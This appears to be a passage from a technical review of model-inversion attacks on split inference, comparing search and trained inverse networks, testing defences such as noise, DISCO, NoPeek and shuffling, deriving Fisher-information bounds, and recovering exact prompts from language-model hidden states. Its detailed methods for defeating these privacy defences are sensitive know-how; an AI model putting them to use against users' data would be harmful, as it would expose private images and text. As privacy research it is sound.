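Perera and colleagues trained their method in 56 hours, the figure in the table, on an A100, a data-centre GPU, with ConvNeXt as the target. Their reimplementation of FIA-Flow took 103 hours. They attribute the difference to FIA-Flow's training, which decodes images and compares them using a perceptual loss, while their method trains entirely on compressed codes.

If DRAG takes 33 minutes per image, the break-even number for the 56-hour method is

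n* ≈ (56 × 60) / 33 ≈ 102 images

This leaves out t_pass and the collection of pairs, which hardly matter here. Even if the trained method took a minute per image, n* would rise only to 105.

The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Perera and colleagues trained on 512 by 512 pixel images, which have about five times as many pixels as Lei and colleagues' images, so training at the smaller size would probably take less time. But Lei and colleagues used RTX A6000 cards, which are slower than an A100 for this kind of work, and this biases the comparison in the other direction. The two methods also require different access, since DRAG needs the client part's weights and the trained method needs only queries.

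Counting training steps leads to a similar estimate without relying on either set of timings. Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow in two stages of 64,000 steps, with eight images per step, so each stage processed 512,000 images. The second stage runs Stable Diffusion and its decoder forwards and backwards, as a DRAG step does. DRAG takes 4,000 steps per image, so the second stage takes about as much computation as 128 DRAG searches. The first stage adds less because it does not use the diffusion network.

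Training a plain inverse network can also take a lot of computation. Lei and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps on batches of 256, or 25.6 million images in all. Their search with total variation takes 20,000 steps per target. If a step takes the same computation per image in both cases, training takes as much as 1,280 searches, though large batches would reduce this somewhat.

An attacker may also care about how long the first image takes. DRAG can recover one in 33 minutes, while the trained method cannot recover any until training ends. Searches for different targets can run on separate GPUs, so an attacker with eight GPUs could recover eight images in that time. But DRAG would need nearly 2,000 GPUs to keep up with a camera that sends one representation per second.

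Ren and colleagues also argue that searches are easy to detect because they make so many queries. This applies only to searches that estimate gradients by querying the device's model. An attacker who has the weights runs the search on their own computer, where the device's owner can't detect it.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither approach always needs more computation. They ask researchers to report the number of targets, training time, hardware, queries and reconstruction quality together, but few do. Lei and colleagues give search times without training hours, and Perera and colleagues give training hours without the time per image, so the calculation above has to combine two studies with different set-ups.

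### What forces retraining

The break-even number applies to one combination of client part, cut layer and defence, because changing any of these usually requires training another inverse network. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet. Perera and colleagues retrained every method on defended representations and again on compressed ones.

When the client part changes, the search needs only the new weights and perhaps a different step size or distance. Lei and colleagues tested 15 combinations of encoder and depth with 30 images each, so DRAG ran 450 searches, which would take about 250 hours at 33 minutes each. Training an inverse network for each combination would have taken 840 hours at 56 hours each.

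Optimisation therefore suits someone who wants to compare many possible places to split a network using a few test images. A trained inverse network suits the operator of a popular app better, because the same client part may produce millions of representations and one inverse network can invert them all.

An attacker who trains a new inverse network can reuse the public images, and running them through the new client part takes minutes. Starting from the old inverse network might also shorten training if the new client part is only a fine-tuned version of the old one.

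Training on fewer pairs mainly saves queries and data collection, and does not necessarily reduce computing time. Ren and colleagues cut their training set from 4,096 images to 128, but if they kept the same schedule, training still processed 512,000 images per stage, using each image 4,000 times instead of 125.

### The cost of the generator

GLASS and DRAG need a trained generator, and Lei and colleagues' times do not include training one. If a suitable generator is already public, the attacker can download it instead of training one. Training time also does not affect a comparison between two methods that use the same generator. This is nearly the case for DRAG and Perera and colleagues' method, which start from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

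The cost matters for images that public generators handle badly, such as an unusual kind of medical scan. If only the search needs a new generator, and training it takes T_gen, the break-even number becomes

n* = (T_train + M · t_query − T_gen) / (t_search − t_pass)

Suppose a plain inverse network takes 50 hours to train, while a generator takes 40 hours to train and a search takes 33 minutes per image. The inverse network needs 10 more hours of training, which it makes up after about 18 images. If the generator took 60 hours to train, the inverse network would take less total time from the first image.

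But the attacker can reuse the generator for other cut layers. Two cut layers require two inverse networks, which take 100 hours to train, and still only one generator. The difference in training time grows to 60 hours, and the break-even number rises to about 109 images in total, or 55 for each cut.

### Reducing the number of steps

The amount of computation DRAG needs depends on how many noise levels it uses and how often it repeats each one. Lei and colleagues found that increasing either number improves the images, especially at deep cuts. They chose 250 levels and 16 repetitions to balance image quality against time.

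DRAG++ shortens its search by starting from an inverse network's output, 30 per cent of the way up the noise schedule. That leaves 75 noise levels and 1,200 steps, which should take about 10 minutes per image instead of 33, though Lei and colleagues do not report a time. The attacker must also train the inverse network. If training took 10 hours, the 23 minutes saved on each image would make up for it after about 26 images.

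Trained generative methods can also use fewer steps. Perera and colleagues' method normally runs its flow network 20 times per image, but the attacker can change this number without retraining. On ConvNeXt, the LPIPS for 10 runs was within 0.001 of that for 20. But a single run gives little more than the blurred average.

Reflow, a second round of training, fixes most of this. Perera and colleagues used the trained network to compute where each random starting point ends up, then trained a second network on those pairs of starting and end points. In the plus-or-minus-one example, a start at 0.3 always ends at +1, so the second network can learn to go there directly instead of averaging over both answers. With one run, reflow lowered LPIPS from 0.421 to 0.184, better than FIA-Flow's 0.201, but raised total training time from 56 to 111 hours.

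If one run of the network takes a tenth of a second, going from 20 runs to one saves 1.9 seconds per image, so it takes about 104,000 images to make up for the extra 55 hours reflow needs. The images are also slightly worse than those from 20 runs of the original network.

Taking more steps doesn't always improve the result. Ren and colleagues replaced FIA-Flow's correction with a conventional diffusion process that repeatedly adds and removes noise. A classifier correctly labelled 4.5 per cent of the reconstructions after 200 steps of this process, compared with 36.8 per cent after one step of FIA-Flow. They attribute the gap to conventional diffusion being designed to generate varied images rather than to recover a particular one.

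## How defences affect each method

Before sending its representation, a device can add noise, blank out some values or shuffle them. The network's owner can also train the client part to keep less of the input. Each of these defences usually makes the server's answers less accurate, because the server still has to work them out from what it receives.

A defence can stop one method and barely affect the other. Optimisation searches for an input whose representation matches h, so it fails if h is wrong or if bad candidates match it almost as well as good ones. An inverse network is given h and returns the kind of input that usually went with similar values in its training pairs. If the attacker collects those pairs from a device running the defence, the network can learn to invert the client part and the defence together.

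### Adding noise

The noise mask adds a new random number, drawn from a Laplace distribution, to every value the device sends. Shredder is similar but draws its noise from a small library of learned distributions.

Suppose the input x is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The client part of the network doubles x, and the device adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 4. If x is 1 and the noise is 4, the server receives 6. A search without a prior finds the input that gives exactly 6, which is 3. Over many inputs, its average squared error is 4, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

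An inverse network trained on noisy pairs learns to treat most of a large value as noise. The best such network returns a tenth of what it receives, or 0.6 for a value of 6, and its average squared error is 0.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is 0.25 for optimisation and 0.20 for the network, so the difference shrinks to 0.05.

A search can also correct for noise if its prior has the right form and weight. When the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², minimising the squared distance minus 2σ² · log p(x) gives the most probable input given h. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) uses this fact. In the example, the search would minimise (h − 2x)² + 16x², which also gives a tenth of h. But for photographs, total variation and the deep image prior only roughly approximate log p(x), so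 noise should usually hurt a search more than an inverse network.

### Blanking out values and channels

The dropout defence sets a random share of the values to zero, often about 90 per cent. The zeros are easy to spot, so an optimisation method can leave those positions out of the distance it minimises. The remaining values are exact, and if the network is split at an early layer, even a tenth of them may determine most of the image. An inverse network has a harder task, because the zeros are in different places every time.

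DISCO trains a small module to choose which channels to remove entirely for each input. An inverse network trains alongside it, learning to reconstruct images from the remaining channels, while the module learns to make those reconstructions fail without harming the server's answers. An optimisation attack that doesn't account for the removed channels tries to match zeros where the client's part of the network would normally output other values.

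### Training the client part to reveal less

Adversarial learning trains the client part against an inverse network, so that it learns to do its task while preventing that network from reconstructing the image. But the client part can succeed by encoding the image in a form that this particular network cannot decode, without removing the information.

NoPeek adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

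L = task loss + ρ · dCor(x, f(x))

dCor is distance correlation, which is high when images that differ a lot also have representations that differ a lot. The weight ρ sets the strength of the defence. Training with this penalty tends to make the representations of different images more alike, so a wrong candidate can match h almost as well as the right one. When Li and colleagues ran GLASS, their search inside a face generator, the final representation distance was about a hundred times smaller with NoPeek than without it. They argue that this kind of training only makes matching harder, and that a strong enough search still succeeds.

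### Shuffling and dropping patches

A vision transformer adds a code for each patch's position at the start, and its later layers do not depend on the order of the vectors. For tasks such as classification, the device can therefore shuffle the vectors before sending them. Shuffling disrupts both methods because a search compares each vector with the wrong patch and a decoder draws each patch in the wrong place. In *Position Matters*, shuffling lowered a standard decoder's average SSIM over eleven cuts from 0.70 to 0.25.

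However, shuffling does not remove any information, and each vector still carries traces of its original position. *Position Matters* uses these traces in an attack called SARA:

1. A classifier predicts which of the 196 positions each vector came from. SARA puts the confident predictions in place and leaves the other positions empty.
2. A masked autoencoder fills in the empty positions from the vectors around them.
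3. A decoder turns the completed grid into an image.

A linear classifier finds the positions almost perfectly in the early layers but much less accurately in the deep ones, while a transformer classifier stays accurate throughout. The paper concludes that shuffling only appears to protect privacy.

Lei and colleagues also tried to undo shuffling when they attacked layer 12 of the CLIP vision transformer. Their small classifier processed one vector at a time and assigned 21.4 per cent of the vectors to the correct position, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. The searches with total variation and the deep image prior failed, but GLASS and DRAG, which searches with a diffusion model, recovered the main features of some images. The results from *Position Matters* suggest that a better classifier would have helped, although the two studies attacked different models.

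Dropping vectors protects the image better because it removes information. Dropping 8 of the original 196 vectors in each block leaves 148 after six blocks. But this also lowers the network's accuracy, and SARA can often infer the missing patches from those that remain. *Position Matters* proposes removing the position codes and retraining the device's blocks to imitate the original ones, so the server's layers need no change. This greatly weakened SARA while preserving the network's accuracy.

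### Seven defences against five attacks

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used the attractiveness classifier and the 40 faces from their other GLASS experiments, and split the network after the third block. Without a defence, the classifier was 79.97 per cent accurate. They chose three strengths for each defence according to how well the inverse network did, and the table gives SSIM at the weakest and strongest. The Siamese defence in the table trains the client part to give inputs with the same label similar representations.

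| Defence | Accuracy | Deep image prior search | Inverse network | GLASS | GLASS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise mask | 78.6 → 77.8% | 0.409 → 0.057 | 0.610 → 0.424 | 0.660 → 0.396 | 0.714 → 0.524 |
| Shredder | 79.2 → 77.7% | 0.475 → 0.481 | 0.604 → 0.596 | 0.668 → 0.646 | 0.695 → 0.697 |
| Dropout | 78.1 → 77.4% | 0.717 → 0.606 | 0.612 → 0.490 | 0.790 → 0.712 | 0.797 → 0.766 |
| DISCO | 79.3 → 79.0% | 0.620 → 0.205 | 0.584 → 0.314 | 0.776 → 0.431 | 0.784 → 0.576 |
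| Adversarial learning | 79.1 → 78.1% | 0.667 → 0.427 | 0.517 → 0.342 | 0.765 → 0.686 | 0.816 → 0.763 |
| NoPeek | 80.0 → 78.6% | 0.233 → 0.178 | 0.376 → 0.352 | 0.554 → 0.343 | 0.678 → 0.532 |
| Siamese | 78.7 → 77.6% | 0.451 → 0.335 | 0.614 → 0.553 | 0.797 → 0.731 | 0.826 → 0.797 |

The fifth attack, the search with total variation, had the lowest SSIM against every defence.

As expected, the inverse network does better than the deep image prior search at every strength of the noise mask, and worse at every strength of dropout. As the noise mask gets stronger, SSIM falls from 0.409 to 0.225 to 0.057 for the deep image prior search, and from 0.610 to 0.549 to 0.424 for the inverse network. At the strongest noise mask setting, the inverse network has a higher SSIM than GLASS, although GLASS has the better LPIPS (0.360 against 0.590).

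The deep image prior search also beats the inverse network under adversarial learning, as expected, because this defence trains the client part to defeat an inverse network. DISCO's training has the same aim, but there the search does better than the inverse network at the weakest setting and worse at the strongest.

NoPeek stands out because its weakest setting lowered the inverse network's SSIM from 0.685 to 0.376 without reducing accuracy. But GLASS++, which combines a trained encoder with a search, still reached 0.678 against NoPeek at that setting, and it had the highest SSIM against all seven defences at both settings.

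Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row, because a given strength does not provide the same protection for every defence. At the weakest settings, the inverse network's SSIM ranges from 0.376 to 0.614. The defences also benefited from an easy task. Li and colleagues point out that DISCO could remove 95 per cent of the channels because a yes-or-no question about a face needs few of them. A network with a harder task would probably lose much more accuracy.

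### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attacker accounts for the defence when inverting the representation. With an inverse network, the attacker trains on pairs of inputs and their defended representations. With optimisation, the attacker can apply the defence to each candidate's representation, ignore the values the defence altered, or undo its changes before starting the search.

When Li and colleagues drew noise from 50 of Shredder's distributions, the noisy representations fell into 50 clearly separate groups. An attacker can therefore work out which distribution the noise in a given representation came from and model only that one, instead of the default library of 20. Li and colleagues report that this greatly improves the search.

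Lei and colleagues measured how adaptation affects DRAG. They assumed that the attacker has the encoder's weights but does not know which channels DISCO removed. The removed channels tend to have smaller values, so the adapted attack leaves channels with a low average magnitude out of the distance. The table gives MS-SSIM and LPIPS for a cut after layer 12 with half the channels removed, along with each network's ImageNet accuracy.

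| Defence | CLIP accuracy | DRAG on CLIP | DINOv2 accuracy | DRAG on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 0.67 / 0.19 | 83.8% | 0.76 / 0.14 |
| DISCO, attack not adapted | 78.0% | 0.08 / 0.74 | 82.9% | 0.57 / 0.29 |
| DISCO, attack adapted | 78.0% | 0.46 / 0.38 | 82.9% | 0.76 / 0.15 |
| NoPeek, strongest setting | 77.9% | 0.45 / 0.38 | 83.2% | 0.50 / 0.30 |

Ignoring the weak channels cancelled almost all of DISCO's protection on DINOv2 and made it possible to recover a large part of the image on CLIP. On CLIP, DRAG had by far the highest MS-SSIM of the four searches with this adaptation but the lowest without it, so its better prior didn't help when the search had the wrong target.

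The attacker did not need to adapt separately to NoPeek, because it changes the client part's weights and the attacker has the changed weights. DRAG also far outperformed the other searches against NoPeek. None of the others exceeded an MS-SSIM of 0.23 on CLIP. Lei and colleagues did not test an inverse network against either defence.

Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, adapted an inverse network in 2022. Their attacker can query the defended client part but cannot read its weights, and works as follows:

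1. Train an undefended shadow model on labelled images like the private ones.
2. Run the same images through the defended client part and the shadow model, and train a "feature distiller" to turn each defended representation into the shadow model's clean one.
3. Train an inverse network on the distiller's output, alternating with further training of the distiller.

One test used a ResNet-50 that predicts gender from CelebA faces. With the network cut after its second block, a plain inverse network had an SSIM of 0.785 on undefended representations. Under adversarial learning, the plain network scored 0.370 and the adapted attack 0.618. The scores were 0.289 and 0.500 with the noise mask, and 0.416 and 0.591 with dropout.

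The plain inverse network also trained on pairs of inputs and defended representations, so collecting the right pairs is not always enough. In principle, one network could learn both the cleaning and the inversion. Splitting the task improved the results, which means the plain network had not learned to use all the information in the defended representation.

At deeper cuts, adaptation helped much less. After the final pooling step, the plain and adapted attacks scored 0.405 and 0.420 under adversarial learning. A generic face would probably score about 0.4, since all the photographs show faces in similar positions. By this standard, the plain network, which scored 0.370 after the second block, recovered almost nothing specific to the person there.

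Perera and colleagues trained and tested their 2026 flow-matching method and its rivals on altered ConvNeXt representations. DISCO removed 40 per cent of the channels, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.0 points from 86.4 per cent. Heavy JPEG compression of the representations lowered it by 0.8 points. The table gives PSNR (in decibels) and LPIPS.

| Method | Unaltered | DISCO | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
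| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 21.8 / 0.431 | 19.4 / 0.509 | 18.1 / 0.645 |
| FIA-Flow | 21.9 / 0.201 | 19.5 / 0.260 | 18.0 / 0.364 |
| FeatInv | 15.2 / 0.346 | 13.2 / 0.462 | 12.8 / 0.536 |
| Perera and colleagues | 20.8 / 0.171 | 18.7 / 0.227 | 16.8 / 0.353 |

JPEG compression, which is designed to save bandwidth, damaged Perera and colleagues' reconstructions more than DISCO did and reduced accuracy less. The reconstructions' segmentation score, which measures how well object outlines match the original, fell from 66 to 60 per cent under DISCO and to 38 per cent under JPEG. The experiment used only one setting of each, so it does not show that compression is the better defence in general.

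Perera and colleagues did not test an optimisation attack. JPEG rounds numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an attacker who has the weights of the client's part of the network could leave compression out of the calculation and treat the rounding errors as noise in the target.

### What a failed attack proves

Researchers who propose a defence often argue as follows:

1. An attack reconstructed the inputs well from undefended representations.
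2. The same attack did badly once the defence was in place.
3. If the defended representations still contained enough information to rebuild the inputs, the attack would have rebuilt them.
4. The defended representations therefore do not contain enough information, and other attacks will fail too.

Experiments can show that an attack worked before a defence and failed after it. Concluding that the defence removed the information also requires assuming that the attack would have succeeded if the information had still been there, which these experiments do not test.

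Testing a defence with only one method can make it look more protective than it is. With the strongest noise mask, an inverse network reconstructed faces with an SSIM of 0.424, while the deep image prior search reached only 0.057 on the same faces, which on its own would suggest near-complete protection. Testing dropout with only an inverse network also overstates its protection, because the search does better. A shuffled transformer looks safe if it is tested only with attacks that expect the patches in order.

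A defence trained against an inverse network is expected to defeat similar networks, because its training searched for representations on which they fail. Testing it with one of them therefore provides little evidence about other attacks. Under the strongest adversarial learning in Li and colleagues' table, the inverse network scored 0.342 and GLASS++ scored 0.763.

A more recent defence, PrivDFS, has some of the same gaps. *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the representation into three shares and sending each to a different server. The device blurs the values, mixes and reorders the channels, adds noise and rearranges patches, so that one share reveals little. Each server computes a partial answer, and the device combines the three. The method assumes that fewer than half of the servers are compromised, which here means at most one.

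One variant of PrivDFS trains against attempts by a diffusion model to rebuild the image from each share. Another uses a secret key for each user to set the mixing and reordering, so an inverse network trained for one key does not work for another. Liu and colleagues report that PrivDFS gives as much privacy as cutting the network at a much deeper layer, with up to 100 times less computation on the device.

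However, their attacker never has the client part's weights and attacks by training an inverse network on queries. The results therefore do not apply to an attacker who extracts the weights from an app. An attacker who also had a user's key could include that user's mixing and reordering in the client part and search for the input by optimisation. The noise and the missing shares would still hinder this search.

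A more convincing test of a defence would include optimisation with a strong prior and a newly trained inverse network of a different design, both adapted to the defence. The defender has the access needed to run both attacks, since they have the weights and can collect any number of pairs of inputs and representations. A defence that passes could still fail against a better attack later.

### Bounds that hold for every attack

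A mathematical bound avoids the problem by limiting the accuracy of all attacks, including those nobody has invented. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derived one for representations with Gaussian noise. They start from a measure of how strongly the representation responds to the input:

dFIL(x) = (1 / dσ²) · Σ (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

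Here d is the number of input values, σ² is the noise variance, and the sum runs over every pair of output and input values. The name stands for diagonal Fisher information leakage. The measure is high when small changes in the input cause large changes in the output compared with the noise.

The average squared error per input value then satisfies

E[ MSE ] ≥ 1 / ( E[dFIL(x)] + P ), with P = (1/d) · E[ ‖∇ log p(x)‖² ]

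P measures how sharply the prior probability of an input changes as the input's values change. For independent normally distributed values, it is 1 divided by their variance. If the inputs are similar, P is large and the bound is low, because an attacker could guess well without seeing the representation.

In the doubling example, the output changes by 2 for each unit of x, the noise variance is 16 and P is 1. So dFIL is 4/16 = 0.25, and the bound is 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8. The best inverse network reached exactly this error. Without P the formula gives 4, which is the error of the search without a prior. This simpler bound applies only to unbiased attacks, whose answers average to the true input. An attacker who always answers 0 has an error of 1, which is below this bound.

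The bound assumes that the attacker knows the client part and the distribution of the inputs, so it covers searches, inverse networks and combinations of them. Its other assumptions are more restrictive:

- The client part must be smooth and its output random. Maeng and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth function and max-pooling with averaging, and add the noise.
- The inputs must have a smooth probability density, which natural images lack, so the researchers add some noise to the images first.
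- For real images, P is an estimate. If it is too low, the bound is too high and an attack can beat it.
- The bound is an average over inputs, so an attacker may reconstruct particular images more accurately. For any one photograph, an attack that always outputs that photograph has no error.

Maeng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 show the problem with estimating P. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images, the estimated bound held against all the attacks they tried. When the standard deviation was 0.01, an attack did better than the bound allowed.

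Adding noise can also sharply reduce the network's accuracy. In one experiment, the noise was set so that 1/dFIL was 10 for a ResNet-18 that normally classifies 92.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a cut after the first layer, accuracy fell to 10.7 per cent, about the level of random guessing. Retraining with noise, narrowing the representation and adding a training penalty raised it to 74.4 per cent. With a cut after the sixth block, where the representation leaks less and needs less noise, the same changes raised accuracy from 78.5 to 92.4 per cent.

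Hwang and colleagues improved the bound in 2026. The 2023 version adds up the sensitivity to all input values, so one well-preserved value can hide the loss of another. Suppose the input is two independent numbers, each with variance 1. The client part multiplies the first by 10 and discards the second, and the device adds noise with variance 1. The 2023 bound is 1/(50 + 1), or about 0.02, which makes the representation look easy to invert. But the attacker learns nothing about the second number, so the lowest possible error averaged over both numbers is about 0.505.

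The new bound treats each direction in the input separately:

E[ MSE ] ≥ (1/d) · Tr[ ( E[I(x)] + S )⁻¹ ]

I(x) is the Fisher information matrix, S is the matrix version of the prior term, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. In the example, this bound is the average of 1/(100 + 1) and 1/(0 + 1), about 0.505, which equals the lowest possible error. A related version also works without noise, where the 2023 bound is always zero, and gives 0.5 in the example.

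The noise-free version of the bound counts only directions that the client part discards for every input. If the client part squares a normally distributed number with mean 0, the attacker can't recover its sign, so the best guess is 0 and the mean squared error equals the number's variance. But the bound is zero, because the output changes with the input almost everywhere. Hwang and colleagues also derived a bound for LPIPS, though it is loose when the representation is much smaller than the input.

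Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs tested the bounds using a search with a diffusion model as its prior and a trained inverse network. No attack beat the bounds. When the client's part of the network was simple and linear, the search did better if the representation had more numbers than the input, and the inverse network did better if the representation had fewer.

For deeper cuts in trained networks, the bounds were often far below the attacks' error. Hwang and colleagues could not tell whether the bounds understate the difficulty of recovering the inputs or the attacks were too weak. They ran only the optimisation attack on those networks, because training an inverse network for each one took too long.

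## Recovering text from language model representations

Each gradient step in an image search changes the pixel values slightly and produces another image. Text is made of discrete tokens (words or word fragments), and there is no token partway between "cat" and "dog". A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. A gradient step changes these numbers slightly, and the result is almost never the embedding of a real token. The attacker can allow such invalid inputs during the search and round to the nearest tokens at the end, or can test real tokens one after another instead of taking small steps.

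The number of valid inputs is finite, which helps the attacker. Picking one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, while the 8-billion-parameter model's representation has 4,096 numbers for each token. An attacker who has the weights can also run a guess through the client part and compare the result with the observed representation. A perfect match almost always means that a text guess is right, whereas many images can produce the same representation at a deep cut.

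Recovering text from a language model's representations depends on allowing only real tokens as inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the model's layers are not one-to-one for arbitrary numerical inputs, so an input that produces nearly the same output need not resemble the original. The paper considers all language models invertible if the inputs are restricted to language, where "invertible" means that someone can find the inverse in practice.

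### One token at a time

Most large language models are causal, meaning the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker can therefore recover a prompt from left to right.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words with the numbers the = 1, cat = 2 and sat = 5. For each word, the client part outputs twice that word's number plus the numbers of all earlier words. A user types "the cat sat", and the server receives 2, 5 and 13. The attacker proceeds as follows:

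1. In first position, "the", "cat" and "sat" would give 2, 4 and 10. The server received 2, so the first word is "the".
2. After "the", the three words would give 3, 5 and 11. The server received 5, so the second word is "cat".
3. After "the cat", they would give 5, 7 and 13. The server received 13, so the third word is "sat".

This takes nine tests, although there are 27 possible three-word prompts. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, it takes at most 6.4 million tests, while the number of possible prompts has 256 digits.

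Thomas, Zahran and colleagues turned this into a practical attack in *Hidden No More* (2025), an earlier version of which was called *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). The same calculation gives slightly different numbers on different GPUs, so they accept a token if its vector is within a small distance of the observed one. They also use a language model to predict likely next tokens and test those first. This cuts the average number of tests per token from half the vocabulary to about 100, and the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

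They tested 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The attack recovered every text exactly from each of six layers of Gemma, between the first and the 26th. On Llama it recovered every text up to layer 16, 99.9 per cent of them at layer 21 and 99.7 per cent at layer 26. Most of the errors involved unexpected line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words, where the language model proposed a wrong token that was just close enough to be accepted.

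The attack requires a causal model, its weights, a calculation that closely reproduces the original one, and very few matching tokens at each step. Wrong matches multiply, so if two tokens matched at every position, a 50-token prompt would have about 10¹⁵ candidates.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar algorithm, SipIt, which uses gradients to decide which tokens to test first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds on average. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. An older gradient method, HardPrompts, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none. SipIt took only slightly longer on deeper layers, whereas searches that reconstruct images from deep layers take longer and usually give worse results.

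The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues give stops searching at the first token within the threshold, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it has to score every token before choosing one. The difference is that SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' own method, has a proof.

### What the injectivity theorem covers

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a causal transformer is almost certain to be injective as a map from prompts to the vector at the last token. For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ after T training steps,

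s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

with probability one. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and maximum prompt length, and at least one attention head in each block. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU and tanh have and ReLU lacks. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

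The three-word example shows why a collision is unlikely. Suppose the attacker sees only the last number, 13. Both "the cat sat" and "cat the sat" produce it, because the client part gives the two earlier words equal weight. If the weights were w₁ and w₂, the outputs for the two prompts would differ by w₂ − w₁. This difference is zero only on the line w₁ = w₂, and a point drawn at random from a plane has probability zero of landing on a given line.

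The proof extends this idea to a whole transformer:

1. The squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the line in the plane.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because suitable weights can separate any two prompts. If they differ at an early token, for example, one attention head can copy that token's information to the last position.
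3. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore does not move the weights into the set where prompts collide.

There are finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once. It applies to mini-batches of any kind. Large language models are usually trained with Adam, which is not included in the theorem's statement.

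Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model without finding a collision.

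The smallest distance on Llama 3.1 was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. The vectors may grow with depth, and the distances are not scaled for vector size, so the increase does not necessarily mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

### From injectivity to recovery

Two outputs can differ but be too close to tell apart. If w₁ is 1.01 instead of 1, "the cat sat" gives 13.01 and "cat the sat" gives 13.02. The model is now injective, but rounding to one decimal place gives both prompts the same output again.

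Rounding also limits how far the theorem, which applies to exact real numbers, can hold on a GPU. A last-token vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, enough to give a separate vector to every possible sequence of up to 3,862 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts more than 30 times as long, so some of them must share a vector. This matters little for typical prompts, because ordinary text is far more predictable than an arbitrary sequence of tokens.

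The most important gap between the theorem and SipIt is in the vectors they require. The theorem guarantees that the last token's vector alone identifies the prompt, but SipIt needs the vector at every position because it matches one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm that uses only the last vector. Without one, an attacker who has only that vector would have to test whole prompts, and there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens.

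Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system storing or transmitting these representations is in effect handling the user's exact words, and that data-protection rules should treat it that way. Their experiments support this well for systems that keep a vector for every token. For systems that keep only one vector per prompt, they have shown that the vector contains the information in the prompt, but not that anyone can recover the prompt from it.

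SipIt provably recovers the prompt from noisy vectors if the error in each vector is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' vectors at that position. In the second step of the example, the candidates give 3, 5 and 11, so the smallest distance is 2 and any error below 1 is harmless. If noise turned the observed 5 into 3.8, the attacker would choose "the" instead of "cat" and would test every later token after the wrong beginning.

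### Rounded weights, noise and shuffling

Many people run language models with weights quantised, or rounded, to eight or four bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in the quantised models they tested. They write that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance between prompts, but this was true only with eight bits. With four bits, the distance rose by a factor of 1.8 on Llama 3.1 and 1.5 on Mistral 7B. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on four-bit versions of these two models, testing about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token.

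Recovering text is harder if the attacker's copy of the model differs from the device's. Thomas and colleagues tested quantisation and noise on Gemma 2, and also shuffled the representations, because several schemes for private inference rely on shuffling. The device can change the order of the token vectors, the order of the numbers inside each vector, or both. A vector of 4,096 numbers has an enormous number of possible orders, and the designers of these schemes took that as a sign that shuffling was safe.

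The attack needs only small changes to undo the shuffling. If the token vectors are out of order, the attacker compares each candidate with all the vectors not yet matched. This works because exactly one vector depends on the first token alone, exactly one on the first two tokens, and so on. If the numbers inside a vector are out of order, the attacker sorts the numbers in both the candidate and observed vectors before comparing them. With both kinds of shuffling, the attack still recovered at least 99.0 per cent of prompts exactly on Gemma and 97.6 per cent on Llama, at every layer tested.

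The designers of two of the schemes had also argued that shuffled representations have a low distance correlation with the input, which the NoPeek defence reduces for images. Thomas and colleagues proved that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another pair and still make reconstruction easier.

Noise combined with shuffling was much more effective. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original text the reconstruction reproduces in the right order, with 1 for a perfect copy. Each ROUGE-L score comes from whichever of six layers was easiest to attack. The last column gives the model's score on LiveBench, a general test of language models, relative to the unaltered model.

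| Change | Not shuffled | Shuffled both ways | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 on token embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
| Noise of 0.1 on token embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Random vector placed before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 98% |
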